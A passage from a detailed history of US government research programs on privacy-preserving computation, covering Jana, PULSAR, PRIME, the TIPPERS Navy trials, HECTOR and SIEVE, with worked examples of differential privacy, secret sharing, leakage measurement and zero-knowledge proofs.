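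For a count, Jana's method amounts to flipping biased coins. Each coin has a probability p of landing heads, the number of flips before the first head sets the size of the noise, and other coins decide whether it is positive, negative or zero. The probability of noise k is then

P(k) = p / (2 − p) × (1 − p)^|k|,

and the privacy parameter ε is ln(1 / (1 − p)). Sarwate gives the example of an analyst who wants the count to be within 10 of the truth nine times out of ten. This works out to a p of about 0.2 and an ε of about 0.22, so one person's record can make any answer at most about a quarter more likely.

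Choosing when to stop flipping is difficult. If the servers stop at the first head, the time they take reveals how large the noise is. If they always flip the same number of coins, the noise has a maximum size, which can also reveal information. Suppose the noise never exceeds 50, and the true count is 101 if a particular person is in the database and 100 if not. An answer of 151 then proves that the person is in the database. Such an answer is very unlikely, but because it is possible, the privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than the standard one. For totals of large numbers, such as incomes, the servers may also need to flip too many coins for the method to be practical.

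An analyst who asks the same question repeatedly can average out the noise. Jana kept a privacy budget, which added up the ε of every query. Ten counts like the one above would add up to an ε of 2.2, which allows one person's record to make a set of answers up to nine times more likely. Galois said that making such budgets practical and understandable was a challenge throughout the project.

### What came of Jana

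Galois describes Jana mainly as a platform for studying how much a given amount of privacy slows the system. Galois released an open-source version, which students at Columbia University used in a course. A Washington think tank's study of data sharing between agencies used a prototype.

The team also built separate tools based on private set intersection, including one for navies planning exercises in the same waters, like the two in the submarine example. The navies had one fixed question, so the tool could use a protocol designed for that question instead of a general-purpose database. The tool is evidence that the problem could be solved, though Galois calls it a prototype and does not say that any navy adopted it.

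### Function secret sharing and PULSAR

Stealth Software Technologies, which had taken part in SPAR, built a data store called PULSAR for Brandeis. The mobile team used it to map crowds during an emergency. Each phone reported which square of the map it was in, and the command centre saw how many phones were in each square but not where any particular phone was.

A phone could do this with ordinary secret sharing. It would write a 1 for its own square and a 0 for every other, then split each number between two servers. But on a map with a million squares, it would have to send each server a million numbers. *Function secret sharing* replaces each list with a short key, from which the server can compute its share of every number.

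Suppose the map has four squares, in two rows, and the phone is in square 3, the first square of the second row. The phone gives each server a seed for each row. A public function stretches each seed into random-looking numbers. Both servers get the same seed for the first row but different seeds for the second:

| | Server A's numbers | Server B's numbers | A minus B, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
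| Row 1 (squares 1 and 2) | 61, 18 | 61, 18 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 (squares 3 and 4) | 40, 77 | 92, 15 | 48, 62 |

The first row is already right, because the numbers cancel out. The second row should come to 1, 0. The phone therefore sends both servers a correction, 53 and 38, and tells server A to add it to both rows and server B to add it only to row 1.

| | Server A's numbers | Server B's numbers | A minus B, modulo 100 |
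|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (squares 1 and 2) | 14, 56 | 14, 56 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 (squares 3 and 4) | 93, 15 | 92, 15 | 1, 0 |

Neither server can tell which row the other treated differently, so neither learns where the phone is. Each server adds up the numbers it computes for all the phones, and the difference between the two sets of totals gives the number of phones in each square.

The trick saves nothing on a map this small, but on a map with a thousand rows of a thousand squares, the phone sends each server about 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Repeating the trick by halving the map again and again reduces this to about twenty small corrections. However, secrecy now depends on the stretched numbers being impossible to distinguish from random ones, a condition that ordinary secret sharing does not require.

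The method is fast for counts and totals that depend on an exact value or a range, such as the number of phones in one map square or the number of patients aged between 60 and 70. The servers do not have to exchange messages while they compute. The method can also fetch a single record privately if both servers hold a copy of the database. It is poorly suited to joins, because whoever makes the keys must know what to look for, and in a join, what to look for depends on data that nobody is allowed to see.

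Stealth tested the crowd map with 100 to 1,000 simulated phones and improved its speed over three versions. If the two servers colluded, they could find every phone. Even without collusion, publishing exact counts would reveal something, since a count of 1 in a remote square shows that somebody is there. A rival version from the University of California, Berkeley, ran in an enclave and used differential privacy to address this problem, but the team never included it in its live demonstrations.

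Stealth has continued to work on multiparty computation for the government. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (America's DataHub, 2025) records a $1.35 million award for a case study with health and policy researchers, running until August 2026.

### The Android release

At the program's last meeting, in March 2020, Baron called a modified version of the Android operating system one of the program's major achievements. Raytheon BBN and a smaller company, Two Six Labs, had developed it over nearly five years. They released it that May as Privacy Enhancements for Android.

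Ordinary apps often receive more data than they need. A weather app may ask for a phone's exact coordinates when a postcode would do. On the modified system, the app can send its request to a protected service, where a small module converts the coordinates into a postcode and passes only the postcode to the app. The company, later called Two Six Technologies, gives the example of a messaging app that no longer needs access to the user's whole contact list.

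A second component, the policy manager, decides whether to grant each request. Developers can declare what an app will use the data for, and the policy manager can check this against the part of the app that made the request. For example, the policy manager could warn the user if a request declared as "navigation" came from a known advertising library.

This was the program's most direct attempt to restrict data to its intended purpose, but it could enforce that restriction only on the phone. Once the app had the postcode, the app could send it anywhere. Raytheon BBN considered enforcement beyond the phone out of scope and did only limited research on it.

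The mobile team's best-known methods did not always need the new system either. The final version of its app Coffeebreak, for example, ran on ordinary Android. The app helped friends find a convenient Starbucks by using a multiparty protocol to compute the midpoint of their locations. Raytheon BBN says this kept each person's location hidden from the others. That cannot be true for two people if their phones learn the exact midpoint, because either person could double it and subtract their own location to find the other's. An earlier version had blurred the locations first.

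DARPA (2020) hoped that Android developers would improve the code, and Baron asked them to work out which parts deserved wider adoption. The release was not ready for everyday use. Two Six Labs' *Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2020) explains that the system accepts protective modules and policy managers only if they carry a trusted digital signature, but the company published the signing key and its password along with the code. Publishing them was convenient for researchers, but it let anyone sign a hostile module for phones running that version.

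The software was based on Android 9, which Google had already replaced by the time of the release. A copy of the public code from June 2025 still used Android 9, which was by then at least six versions behind. No phone maker or government agency appears to have adopted the software. In 2021, Google gave users of ordinary Android a choice between precise and approximate location, which is similar to the postcode example, but there is no evidence that it took the idea from Brandeis.

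## The coalition relief scenario and the Navy trials, 2016 to 2020

The enterprise team in DARPA's Brandeis program worked on data sharing between states that need each other's help but do not fully trust each other. Led by SRI International, the team built a platform called PRIME (Privacy-preserving Information Mediation for Enterprises), which dealt with several nations only in simulation. Biometric Update reports that DARPA awarded SRI's contract through the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command. The program's sensor team took a different system, TIPPERS, aboard Navy ships, where it monitored American crews and did not share data between nations.

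### A typhoon and an epidemic

Myers and colleagues set their scenario in three fictional nations named after the Philippine islands of Cebu, Bohol and Siquijor. Each nation has five communities. A typhoon has done severe damage, and a deadly infectious disease is spreading. Ships from several countries are close enough to bring food, water and medicine or to evacuate the injured, but relations between their governments range from friendly to hostile. Each community and nation has a response coordinator, and an international coordinator handles problems that cross borders.

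The team chose disaster relief because such coalitions form regularly and involve several kinds of secret. Patients want their medical records kept private. Officials may want to hide some facts about the disease, since panic could make people flee and carry it to other communities. Navies want to hide their ships' locations and capabilities. SRI adds that an aid organisation may not want the groups it helps to know how it divides its supplies among them.

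PRIME's designers worried more about partners who misuse their access than about hackers. Such a partner might ask far more questions than anyone expected, or combine answers that are harmless separately. Encryption does not prevent this, so PRIME also needed rules on who could ask what and a running estimate of how much each partner had learned.

The platform used software called SIMON to check users' identities and connect its services. SIMON was already the basis for a system that US Southern Command used to share unclassified information with partner nations. Reusing it was sensible because officers are more likely to accept an addition to a system they know than a replacement for it.

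### Fitting a question to each owner's rules

Suppose a coordinator asks for the name, gender, birth date and nationality of every evacuee who has tested positive for a new virus. Japan allows this for its citizens. The United States withholds birth dates, and New Zealand withholds gender. PRIME rewrites the question as separate questions, one for each set of rules, and merges the results. A system that could only accept or reject the original question would have to reject it.

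| Evacuees from | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|
| Japan | Name, gender, birth date, nationality |
| United States | Name, gender, nationality |
| New Zealand | Name, birth date, nationality |

Rules can also exclude whole records. If a coordinator may see data only on people older than thirteen, PRIME adds that condition to the question. If the rules forbid figures for single communities, PRIME tries again with figures for the whole nation. A nation's rules override those of its communities.

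People who ask the same question can therefore get different answers. In the epidemic, the international coordinator sees only national figures. The coordinator for Cebu City sees the city's figures, while Bohol's national coordinator sees figures for each community in Bohol but only national figures elsewhere.

People can combine the answers to separate questions even when rules govern each question. Anyone who has a nation's total and the figures for four of its five communities can work out the fifth by subtraction. PRIME's rules can take a user's earlier requests into account, but the data's owner has to foresee which combinations are dangerous. Two coordinators can also share their answers outside the system.

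Another weakness came from the encrypted database, Jana, which at the time supported only part of the SQL query language. PRIME therefore broke complex questions into simpler ones and combined the results itself. This let whoever ran PRIME see intermediate results that the database would have kept hidden. Myers and colleagues suggested moving this processing to the requester's computer and encrypting the intermediate results in transit, though the requester might then be able to read them.

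PRIME also enforced the rules outside the encryption, so the coalition had to trust its operator. To that extent, the coalition still relied on the kind of custodian that these methods were supposed to replace. By the end of Brandeis, according to Galois, Jana could enforce some rules inside its protocol, based on each user's role.

Coalitions share much of their information outside databases, and Myers and colleagues listed handling text, images and slides among the problems they had yet to solve. SRI's solution for documents was a set of Microsoft Office add-ins. The author marks each paragraph with the attributes a reader must have, such as an organisation, a role or a level of access, and the software encrypts it so that only keys with those attributes can open it. Everyone receives the same file, so nobody has to prepare a separate version for each ally. However, the encryption does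 not control what readers do with a paragraph once they have opened it, and they can copy it.

### Assigning deliveries when costs are secret

One task in the scenario was to decide which country should supply which community. Each community needs a certain amount of a good such as food, and a single country must meet that need in full. A country can supply several communities if it has enough. Each country also has a private cost for each delivery, which may be the expense of getting there or a measure of how unwilling it is to go. The countries enter their costs into a multiparty computation, which reveals only the assignments.

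When there were two providers, Myers and colleagues had the protocol pick the cheaper one only some percentage of the time, P, because always picking it would reveal to everybody whose cost was lower.

Suppose that provider A's cost is $100,000, provider B's is $140,000 and P is 80 percent. An observer with no other information who sees A get the job can be only 80 percent sure that A was cheaper. But the delivery costs $8,000 more on average, because B gets the job one time in five. Setting P to 50 percent would hide the ranking completely but raise the average extra cost to $20,000.

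The random choice hides the result of a single comparison better than it hides a lasting advantage. If A is cheaper everywhere because it has a base nearby, it will win about eight in ten deliveries, and that pattern will reveal its advantage. A state that doesn't want to help can also enter a falsely high cost, although the random choice may still give it the job.

### How much a "no" reveals

In another task, a coordinator must find berths on nearby ships for badly injured people before a deadline. The navies will help but do not want to disclose each ship's location, top speed or number of free berths.

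The coordinator can find enough berths without asking exactly how many each ship has. Suppose it needs 64 berths and no ship has more than 63. It asks each ship whether it can provide 32. If two can, the coordinator has enough. If not, it asks those that can about a larger number and the others about a smaller one, until the confirmed numbers add up to 64.

PRIME measured what such answers reveal in bits. If an observer thinks that a secret has various possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

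H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

When all values are equally likely, the uncertainty in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. If a ship's capacity is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 63, the uncertainty is 6 bits. The leakage is how much an answer reduces that uncertainty.

The coordinator could first ask which ships can arrive in time, and then ask only those ships about berths. If a ship answers "no" when asked whether it has at least 32 berths, the possible numbers of berths are 0 to 31. The uncertainty falls from 6 bits to 5, so the answer leaks one bit.

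The coordinator can instead ask in a single question whether the ship can arrive in time with 32 free berths. If the ship has an even chance of arriving in time, regardless of its capacity, four cases are equally likely.

| | Fewer than 32 berths | 32 berths or more |
|---|---|---|
| Can arrive in time | No | Yes |
| Cannot arrive in time | No | No |

A "no" leaves three of them. In two of the three, the ship has fewer than 32 berths, so the probability of this rises only from one half to two thirds. The remaining uncertainty about its capacity is

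5 + (−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓) ≈ 5.92 bits.

The 5 bits are the uncertainty within whichever half contains the true number, and the rest is the uncertainty about which half that is. The answer has leaked only about 0.08 bits of information on capacity.

A "yes" to the combined question still leaks a full bit about capacity, and it also reveals that the ship is close enough to help. On average, the combined question leaks 0.31 bits about capacity per ship. Asking the two questions separately leaks 0.5 bits, because half the ships are too far away and are never asked about berths.

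Some of this reduction in leakage may be temporary. If a ship answers "no" and an aircraft later spots it just outside the harbour, the coordinator can rule out distance as the reason and infer that the ship had fewer than 32 berths, which reveals the rest of the bit.

Repeated questions can also reveal one secret instead of another. Suppose a ship answers "no" when asked whether it can arrive in time with at least 32 free berths, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Either it has no free berths or it cannot arrive in time, and the odds are 64 to 1 that it cannot arrive. The coordinator has learned almost nothing about the ship's capacity, but now knows that the ship is probably too far away to arrive in time. A navy would probably mind revealing location more than capacity, but a total in bits does not distinguish between the two.

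Myers and colleagues compared the two ways of asking in simulated searches, tracking how much information leaked about American support ships. When the coalition did not need these ships, they dropped out of the search early and little leaked, but when it did need them, further questions narrowed down their capacity. The states that contribute most therefore reveal most, which gives a secretive navy a reason to contribute less.

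### Refusing a question before it does harm

A running total of leakage can show an owner that a partner has learned too much, but only after the fact. Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues (2018), in *What's the Over/Under?*, used the same kind of evacuation to study how to refuse a question before the answer reveals too much. They measured risk as the probability that an observer could guess the secret in one try. For the ship with up to 63 berths, this probability starts at 1 in 64. It rises to 1 in 32 after a "no" to the plain question, and to 1 in 48 after a "no" to the combined one.

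The owner sets a limit on the chance of a correct guess, and the system refuses any question with a possible answer that would raise the chance above that limit. It has to consider all possible answers, because a refusal that depended on the true answer would itself reveal information. If the limit is 1 in 40, the system must refuse both the plain question and the combined one, because a "yes" to either would raise the chance to 1 in 32. This applies even though the combined question leaks little on average.

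These probabilities are hard to calculate quickly when the secrets have many possible values and the questions accumulate. Suppose a coordinator asks whether a ship is within four squares of an island, counting only horizontal and vertical moves on a grid. A "yes" leaves a diamond of 41 possible squares, so the chance of guessing the right one is 2.4 percent. After several questions, the remaining area can have a complicated shape that is slow to track exactly. Drawing a box around it is fast but imprecise.

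In one example with two such diamonds, the exact method gave a risk of 2.6 percent and the boxes gave 3.6 percent. Sweet and colleagues kept the boxes but tested 1,000 random points to see how many were still possible. This lowered the estimate to 2.8 percent, with 90 percent confidence. A second technique used the program to work out which values were definitely possible. It gave 3.2 percent with certainty. They found their techniques came close to the exact method's precision and ran orders of magnitude faster.

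An underestimate is more serious than an overestimate, which only makes the system refuse some harmless questions. The most likely cause of an underestimate is a wrong assumption about what the observer already knows. Sweet and colleagues assumed that the coordinator initially knew only the range of possible values, but a real coordinator who knew a ship's class could look up roughly how many people it carries.

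Galois' *Measuring the Privacy of Computations* describes a related tool for programs written for SCALE, the protocol software that Jana used. Before a program runs, the tool estimates the expected leakage, and afterwards it estimates the leakage from the particular result. For the combined berth question, the expected leakage would be 0.31 bits, and the leakage afterwards would be either 0.08 or 1 bit, depending on the result.

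### From berths to harbours

The team later worked on planning whole deliveries. In January 2019, Baron showed a version in which three nations had to dock their ships at ten ports by a deadline. The nations kept each ship's position, top speed and draft secret, and the country receiving aid kept its harbours' depths, free berths and unloading equipment secret. A two-party protocol worked out which ships could use which ports. A three-party protocol then assigned the ships so that no port received many more than another.

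The schedule itself still reveals information about the ships. A ship due in 24 hours that can make 20 knots must be within 480 nautical miles of the port, and its draft must be less than the harbour's depth. *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Scheduling for Coalition Operations* (2019) therefore combined the protocol with leakage estimates, so that owners could see what a schedule might expose and the software could adjust the schedule to meet their privacy requirements.

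The scenario showed that PRIME's parts could work together on a realistic task. However, the islands and the epidemic were invented, and Myers and colleagues describe no trial in which officials of different states entered real secrets. In *I Was Told There Would be Blockchain*, Baron (2023) listed Brandeis as completed and used the phone app Coffeebreak, not PRIME, as an example of what it had produced.

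### The tool for clashing exercises

Galois built its set-intersection tool for navies to prevent "accidental engagement", in which one force attacks another by mistake.

If the navies compare plans using squares 10 miles wide, two submarines a mile apart on either side of a boundary are in different squares, and the protocol finds no match. One navy can solve this by also listing the eight squares around each of its own. The protocol then finds every pair of submarines within 10 miles of each other, but it may also report a match for submarines as much as 28 miles apart. That navy's list also becomes up to nine times as long.

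Allowing longer lists also makes it easier for one navy to discover the other's plan by submitting guesses, as the TSA could do with a telephone directory. If the area has 400 squares and the exercise lasts 14 days, a list of every square on every day has only 5,600 entries. The navies could agree on a maximum length beforehand and reject any longer list.

There is little public evidence about testing. In a later article, Galois wrote that it had demonstrated its set-intersection technology for checking operations against each other to "U.S. defense agencies and others". It named no navy and gave no running times. A demonstration to American agencies can show that the software works, but not that two governments would agree to rely on it. Galois also suggested in the article that police forces could use the technology. In every American state, they already have an organisation that holds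 their plans and checks for clashes between operations. The protocol would spare it from keeping all the plans in one database that someone might break into.

Interest in the general problem has continued outside the military. In *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Collision Detection for UAVs using PSI*, van de Haterd (2026) examined whether drones from independent operators could use private set intersection to avoid each other without exchanging routes. Drones are harder in one respect because they need the answer in flight, whereas navies can compare exercise plans weeks ahead.

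### Sensors on a destroyer

The University of California, Irvine, developed TIPPERS (Testbed for IoT-based Privacy-preserving Pervasive Spaces) to track how people use buildings. IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday devices that send data over a network. In 2019 the team installed TIPPERS on a destroyer for Trident Warrior, the US Navy's annual experiment with new technology at sea. *Transitioning from testbeds to ships* (Archer, August and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial.

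The team first rehearsed in a laboratory at a Navy research centre in San Diego, which it divided into five zones. One test checked whether the system could detect a visitor entering an office area while the location data stayed encrypted. In another, a security officer saw the approximate number of people in each place, noticed an unusual crowd and asked for exact figures. In an emergency the officer could see everything, including individuals' movements, but the system recorded the access so that others could later judge whether it was justified.

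On the ship, the team had the use of four areas:

| Area | Equipment |
|---|---|
| Mess deck | 24 Bluetooth beacons, one under each table, and a Wi-Fi access point |
| Library | 4 beacons, a Wi-Fi access point, 6 power meters, 4 small computers and a smart card reader |
| Gym | 2 beacons |
| Store | 2 beacons |

The team also had 30 smartphones for sailors to carry, which detected nearby beacons and sent their readings over Wi-Fi. Only the mess deck and the library had the team's access points, so a phone in the gym or the store kept its readings until the sailor carrying it came back into range. The ship's network linked the areas, but its security rules were so strict that the team ran a private network on top of it to avoid configuring every sensor separately.

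PULSAR stored data that the system needed to count quickly, Jana could handle more complex questions, and a third component added noise to the counts that commanders saw. The team tried ten scenarios, including counting people on the mess deck, detecting falls, finding unregistered phones, controlling access to the library and sending secure messages. Fall detection was first meant to detect a man overboard, but Navy staff pointed out that stairwells were dangerous too.

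Four areas were too few to show how the system would handle a whole ship, so the team simulated the crew's movements through more than 70 spaces over two weeks. The simulation used schedules from the Navy and generated more than 2.3 million records of phones connecting to the network. It showed that the noise added by differential privacy, which hardly matters in a count of 200 people, can make a count of four useless. The team therefore concentrated on periods of six and 24 hours instead of ten minutes.

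### "Are you tracking me?"

The mess deck experiments took the most time. Researchers approached sailors queuing for food and explained the study. Those who agreed received a phone, and an observer recorded their movements on paper to check the sensors' accuracy.

Almost every enlisted sailor, and many officers, raised concerns about privacy. They asked "are you tracking me?" and how the team would use the data. The team answered that it would use the data in its simulations and to measure how people used the space, and that it would not attach an identity to any movement. The researchers remarked that it was odd to collect data about individuals in order to study their privacy.

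People who join the armed forces give up some privacy, but Archer and colleagues found that sailors on board still valued what they had left. They live close together for months with little time to themselves. Senior officers may worry that constant monitoring will damage morale and make people leave the service. An enemy who picks up radio signals from tags and phones may also be able to follow the troops who carry them.

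The cryptography could address only some of these concerns. It could protect the location data from someone who broke into the server, and the noise could hide individuals from an officer viewing the ordinary display. But the ship's command could still obtain exact data when it decided it had good reason, so a sailor worried about superiors had to depend on the access rules and the record of who had obtained the data.

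### How much noise hides a sailor

The team also studied how much noise the system should add. Suppose a commander sees the average time sailors spent in each place each day. An attacker wants to know how long one sailor stayed, and already knows the times of everyone else who was there.

If there are 20 sailors and the average is exact, the attacker can multiply it by 20 and subtract the 19 known times to get the remaining one. To prevent this, the system adds random noise to the average. Changing one sailor's time by one minute moves the average by a twentieth of a minute, so the standard method uses noise with a typical size of 1/(20ε) minutes. When ε is 0.5, this is six seconds, which makes no practical difference to the commander. But the attacker multiplies the noise by 20 along with the average, so the typical error in the attacker's result is two minutes.

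The number of sailors cancels out. Nine times out of ten, the attacker's error will be less than

ln(10) / ε ≈ 2.3 / ε minutes.

Archer and colleagues used a more general calculation that also accounted for what an attacker could guess from other sailors' habits. Their results are close to the simple formula's predictions, except that these habits help the attacker when the noise is large.

| ε | Error from the formula | Finding of Archer and colleagues |
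|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 minutes | More than 5 minutes for most sailors |
| 0.5 | 4.6 minutes | 4 to 5 minutes |
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | Within 1 minute |

The average stay was eight or nine minutes, so an error of four or five minutes hides a good deal, while an error of less than one hides very little. Some sailors were so predictable that even strong noise did not protect them. (These values of ε refer to a change of one minute in a sailor's time, so they are not comparable with those for Jana, which refer to adding or removing a whole record.)

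Repeated answers weaken the protection that noise gives here, as they did in Jana. If a sailor spends the same amount of time at breakfast every day and the commander receives a new average each day for two weeks, the range for an ε of 0.5 shrinks from 4.6 minutes to about 1.2. But few real attackers would know the exact times of everyone except their target, and the system could use less noise against an attacker who knew less.

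The study used 150 simulated people whose times had the same averages and spread as the sailors' real times, because the real data were classified and the researchers could not share them. This was reasonable for a first estimate, but the simulation could not reproduce everything that might help an attacker, such as friends who always eat together.

### The second trial

The US Navy used TIPPERS again in Trident Warrior 2020, which ran for five months, mostly off Southern California. The Navy reported that the system tracked people and equipment in near real time. The exercise took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Navy thought TIPPERS might help check that people stayed within quarantine zones. Further assessment suggested that it could also detect when people were close together and trace an infected person's earlier contacts.

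Every other year, Trident Warrior includes experiments off Hawaii during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise. In 2020, the two were held separately because of the pandemic. Coalition partners took part in other Trident Warrior experiments that year, but TIPPERS still located only one navy's people and equipment.

Mehrotra and colleagues state in their final report that TIPPERS "has been transitioned to navy", and mention the two exercises and a 2021 innovation award from the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command. The exercises were trials, and the award shows that the Navy thought well of the work, but neither shows that the Navy took over running and maintaining the software.

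## Compilers, zero-knowledge proofs and chips, 2016 to 2026

Cryptographers had to design Jana, PRIME and the satellite protocols, and an agency that wanted a different calculation would have needed its own cryptographers. From 2016 IARPA paid for software that would let ordinary programmers do this work. DARPA turned to two other problems: a party could rarely prove a claim about secret data without revealing the data, and homomorphic encryption was still too slow for most uses.

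### Programming without a cryptographer

In July 2016 IARPA awarded $1 million to Galois, working with the New Jersey Institute of Technology, for a one-year study called RAMPARTS (Machi, in *IARPA program seeks more efficient data security*). The team studied whether people who know no cryptography could write programs for homomorphic encryption. In Route Fifty's *Computing with encrypted data*, David Archer, who led the work at Galois, called programming for homomorphic encryption "a bit worse than using Assembly language 30 years ago". In assembly language, the programmer must spell out every step the processor takes.

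A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can carry out. It has more to do when the data is encrypted. Heiligman gives the example of converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, which the programmer writes as C = (F − 32) / 1.8. Homomorphic encryption cannot divide directly, so the compiler has to replace the division with a multiplication by about 0.556. It also has to choose an encryption scheme and a key size, and keep noise from ruining the result. The data's owner then encrypts 98.6, and the server returns an encrypted 37.

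A good compiler also rearranges the calculation. Multiplying four secret values, a × b × c × d, from left to right takes three multiplications, one after another. Computing a × b and c × d at the same time and then multiplying the results takes only two successive steps. For 1,024 values, the number of successive steps falls from 1,023 to ten. This saves rounds of messages in multiparty computation and allows smaller encrypted numbers in most modern homomorphic schemes.

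The study produced a system, also called Ramparts (Archer, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2019). The programmer writes in Julia, an ordinary language for scientific computing. Ramparts runs the program with symbols in place of the data, which turns the program into one long formula, and then converts that formula into an efficient series of additions and multiplications.

In Route Fifty's *IARPA explores easy-to-use cryptography* (2017), Archer explained that programmers get less done for a while after they take up a new tool, and that managers judge them on what they get done. Archer saw this as another obstacle, which better software would only partly remove. In Computerworld's *How to make Fully Homomorphic Encryption "practical and usable"*, Archer said IARPA would decide what to do with the results but thought they might become open source. IARPA then moved on to HECTOR, a much larger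 program for which RAMPARTS had served as a trial.

### HECTOR

HECTOR stands for Homomorphic Encryption Computing Techniques with Overhead Reduction, but it also covered multiparty computation and other methods. The designer of a system would describe the parties, their secrets, the ways they might cheat and the network between them. HECTOR's tools would then suggest suitable protocols, estimate the resources needed, produce the program and check its security.

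Suppose two navies have a tool for comparing exercise plans and want to admit two more members, one of which connects by satellite and might break the protocol. A cryptographer would have to redesign a hand-built tool, but HECTOR was meant to let the designer change the description and rerun HECTOR's tools.

IARPA planned to test this under a range of conditions. The tests would involve from two to more than 1,000 participants, who would range from harmless to malicious. The networks would range from a local cable to a satellite link. The sample applications included sealed auctions, elections and treaty negotiations.

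Heiligman's most unusual example concerned the court that authorises American intelligence surveillance in secret. The tools would let a member of the public verify, without seeing the case, that the investigators' application followed the law, that the court order covered only what they asked for, that the search of a telephone company's database matched the order, and that the results were lawful to hand over. This seems feasible for rules a computer can apply, such as a limit on dates or on the number of people searched, but it is hard to see how a program could decide whether a suspicion was reasonable.

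The program had three phases:

| Phase | Length | Main task | Speed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | Design the languages and tools | Measure the starting point |
| 2 | 2 years | Build them | Single protocols 10 times faster |
| 3 | 2 years | Improve them and add a new kind of cryptography | Single protocols 100 times faster, combined ones 10 times |

Combining methods adds overhead, which is probably why the target for combined protocols was lower. Heiligman listed excessive overhead as a risk and wrote that if HECTOR failed to remove the bottlenecks, it could at least find them. To test the languages, evaluators would give each team 20 small problems it had not seen and a month to program them, then count the correct solutions and the lines of code.

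In 2019 ODNI, the intelligence office that includes IARPA, announced contracts for teams led by Galois, IBM, Stealth Software Technologies, Northeastern University and Purdue University. The evaluators were MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had tested SPAR, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches HECTOR*. Galois received $15.2 million over five years. Its system, Verona, would again build on Julia (ExecutiveBiz's *Galois to Develop Secure Computing Tech Under IARPA Program*).

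IARPA had planned to run HECTOR from May 2018 to April 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts HECTOR BAA*. Five-year contracts announced in 2019 would have taken it to about 2024. IARPA's page, *HECTOR*, describes the program's aims and refers readers to Google Scholar for publications, but it does not give an end date, report results against the speed targets or name any agency that took over the tools.

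HECTOR's terms made a direct handover to agencies unlikely. IARPA asked for "research-grade" rather than "production-grade" software, so an agency would have had to rebuild it before relying on it. IARPA said in 2017 that more than 70 percent of its completed research had passed to government partners, but that figure predates HECTOR and covers fields as different as translation and quantum computing.

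Google now develops HEIR, one of the most active compilers of this kind. *HEIR* (2025) presents it as a general compiler for homomorphic encryption and notes that Apple, Microsoft and Google already run systems based on such encryption. In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), Kun, one of HEIR's developers, shows that a single command can turn a small trained model into a program for encrypted data. Programmers need a cryptographer's help less often than they did at the time of RAMPARTS, ten years earlier, but Kun adds that preparing a model for HEIR is not yet automatic and that trading precision against speed still takes expertise in homomorphic encryption.

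### Proving a claim without the evidence

DARPA's Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE) program dealt with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a ship's radio operator must prove to an allied station that he or she knows a secret number, 7, without sending it. The fleet's headquarters has given the station 2⁷ modulo 23, which is 13. As in the watch-list example, real systems use numbers so long that no one can work out the secret from the number the station holds.

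1. The operator picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The station replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The operator multiplies the secret by the challenge and adds the random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. The operator sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (Dividing by 11 is safe because 2¹¹ is 1 modulo 23.)
4. The station calculates 2³, which is 8, and 16 × 13³, which is also 8 modulo 23. The two match, so it accepts.

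An impostor who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare a first message to fit it, but that message would fail for every other challenge. The impostor therefore has a one in eleven chance of succeeding, and practically no chance with the much larger numbers used in practice.

The station learns nothing about the 7, because the operator's random number disguises the answer. More generally, anyone could forge a record of this conversation without knowing the secret, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating a first message to match. The record therefore cannot contain any information about the secret. The station is convinced only because it saw the first message before it chose the challenge.

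To prove a statement about a whole computation, the prover first has to turn the computation into a long series of additions and multiplications. The prover then commits to every secret value in the series and shows that each step follows from the earlier ones.

One way to make the commitments is to give the prover a tag, k + x × D, for each secret value x, where only the verifier knows k and D. If k is 20 and D is 7, the tag for 4 is 48. To pass off the 4 as a 5, the prover would need the tag 55, which it cannot work out without knowing D. As with shares, additions need no messages but multiplications do.

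### Proving that software has a flaw

A security analyst who publishes a flaw in important software helps attackers, but if the analyst tells only the vendor, the vendor can ignore it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool from Galois that lets the analyst prove the flaw exists while keeping the details secret. The tool can write its statements in the format developed for SIEVE, so different proof systems can process them.

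The analyst and the verifier both start from the program's public source code. Cheesecloth translates it into instructions for a simple imaginary processor and builds a series of additions and multiplications that checks every step of a run. The analyst secretly supplies an input that triggers the flaw. The verifier learns that the run followed the processor's rules and that the flaw occurred.

Suppose a program reserves 16 places in memory for an image and copies the image in without checking its size. A file with 20 pixels then overwrites four places that belong to something else. A general test for this error would have to track every place in memory, which would make the proof enormous. The analyst already knows where the error will happen, so he or she secretly commits to one address at the start, and the proof tracks only that address.

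Leaks are harder to prove. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the OpenSSL encryption library, let a client read part of a server's memory by overstating the length of a message it asked the server to send back. If the client sent four letters and claimed to have sent 4,000, the server returned the four letters and the next 3,996 characters in its memory, which might include another user's password.

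One could prove such a leak by running the server twice with different passwords and showing that the attacker receives different replies, but this doubles the work. Cuéllar and colleagues instead labelled the password with the connection it came from, then checked whether data with that label went out on another connection. Ordinary security tools also label data, but they raise an alarm whenever a leak is possible. A proof requires certainty, so Cheesecloth drops the claim as soon as it is unsure where data came from. It may therefore fail to prove a real leak, but it never proves a false one. Labelling made the proof 31 percent smaller than one with two runs.

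The group tested three known flaws on a server with 128 processor cores.

| Software | Flaw | Program steps | Multiplications | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for a games console | Writes outside its memory | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Writes outside its memory | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
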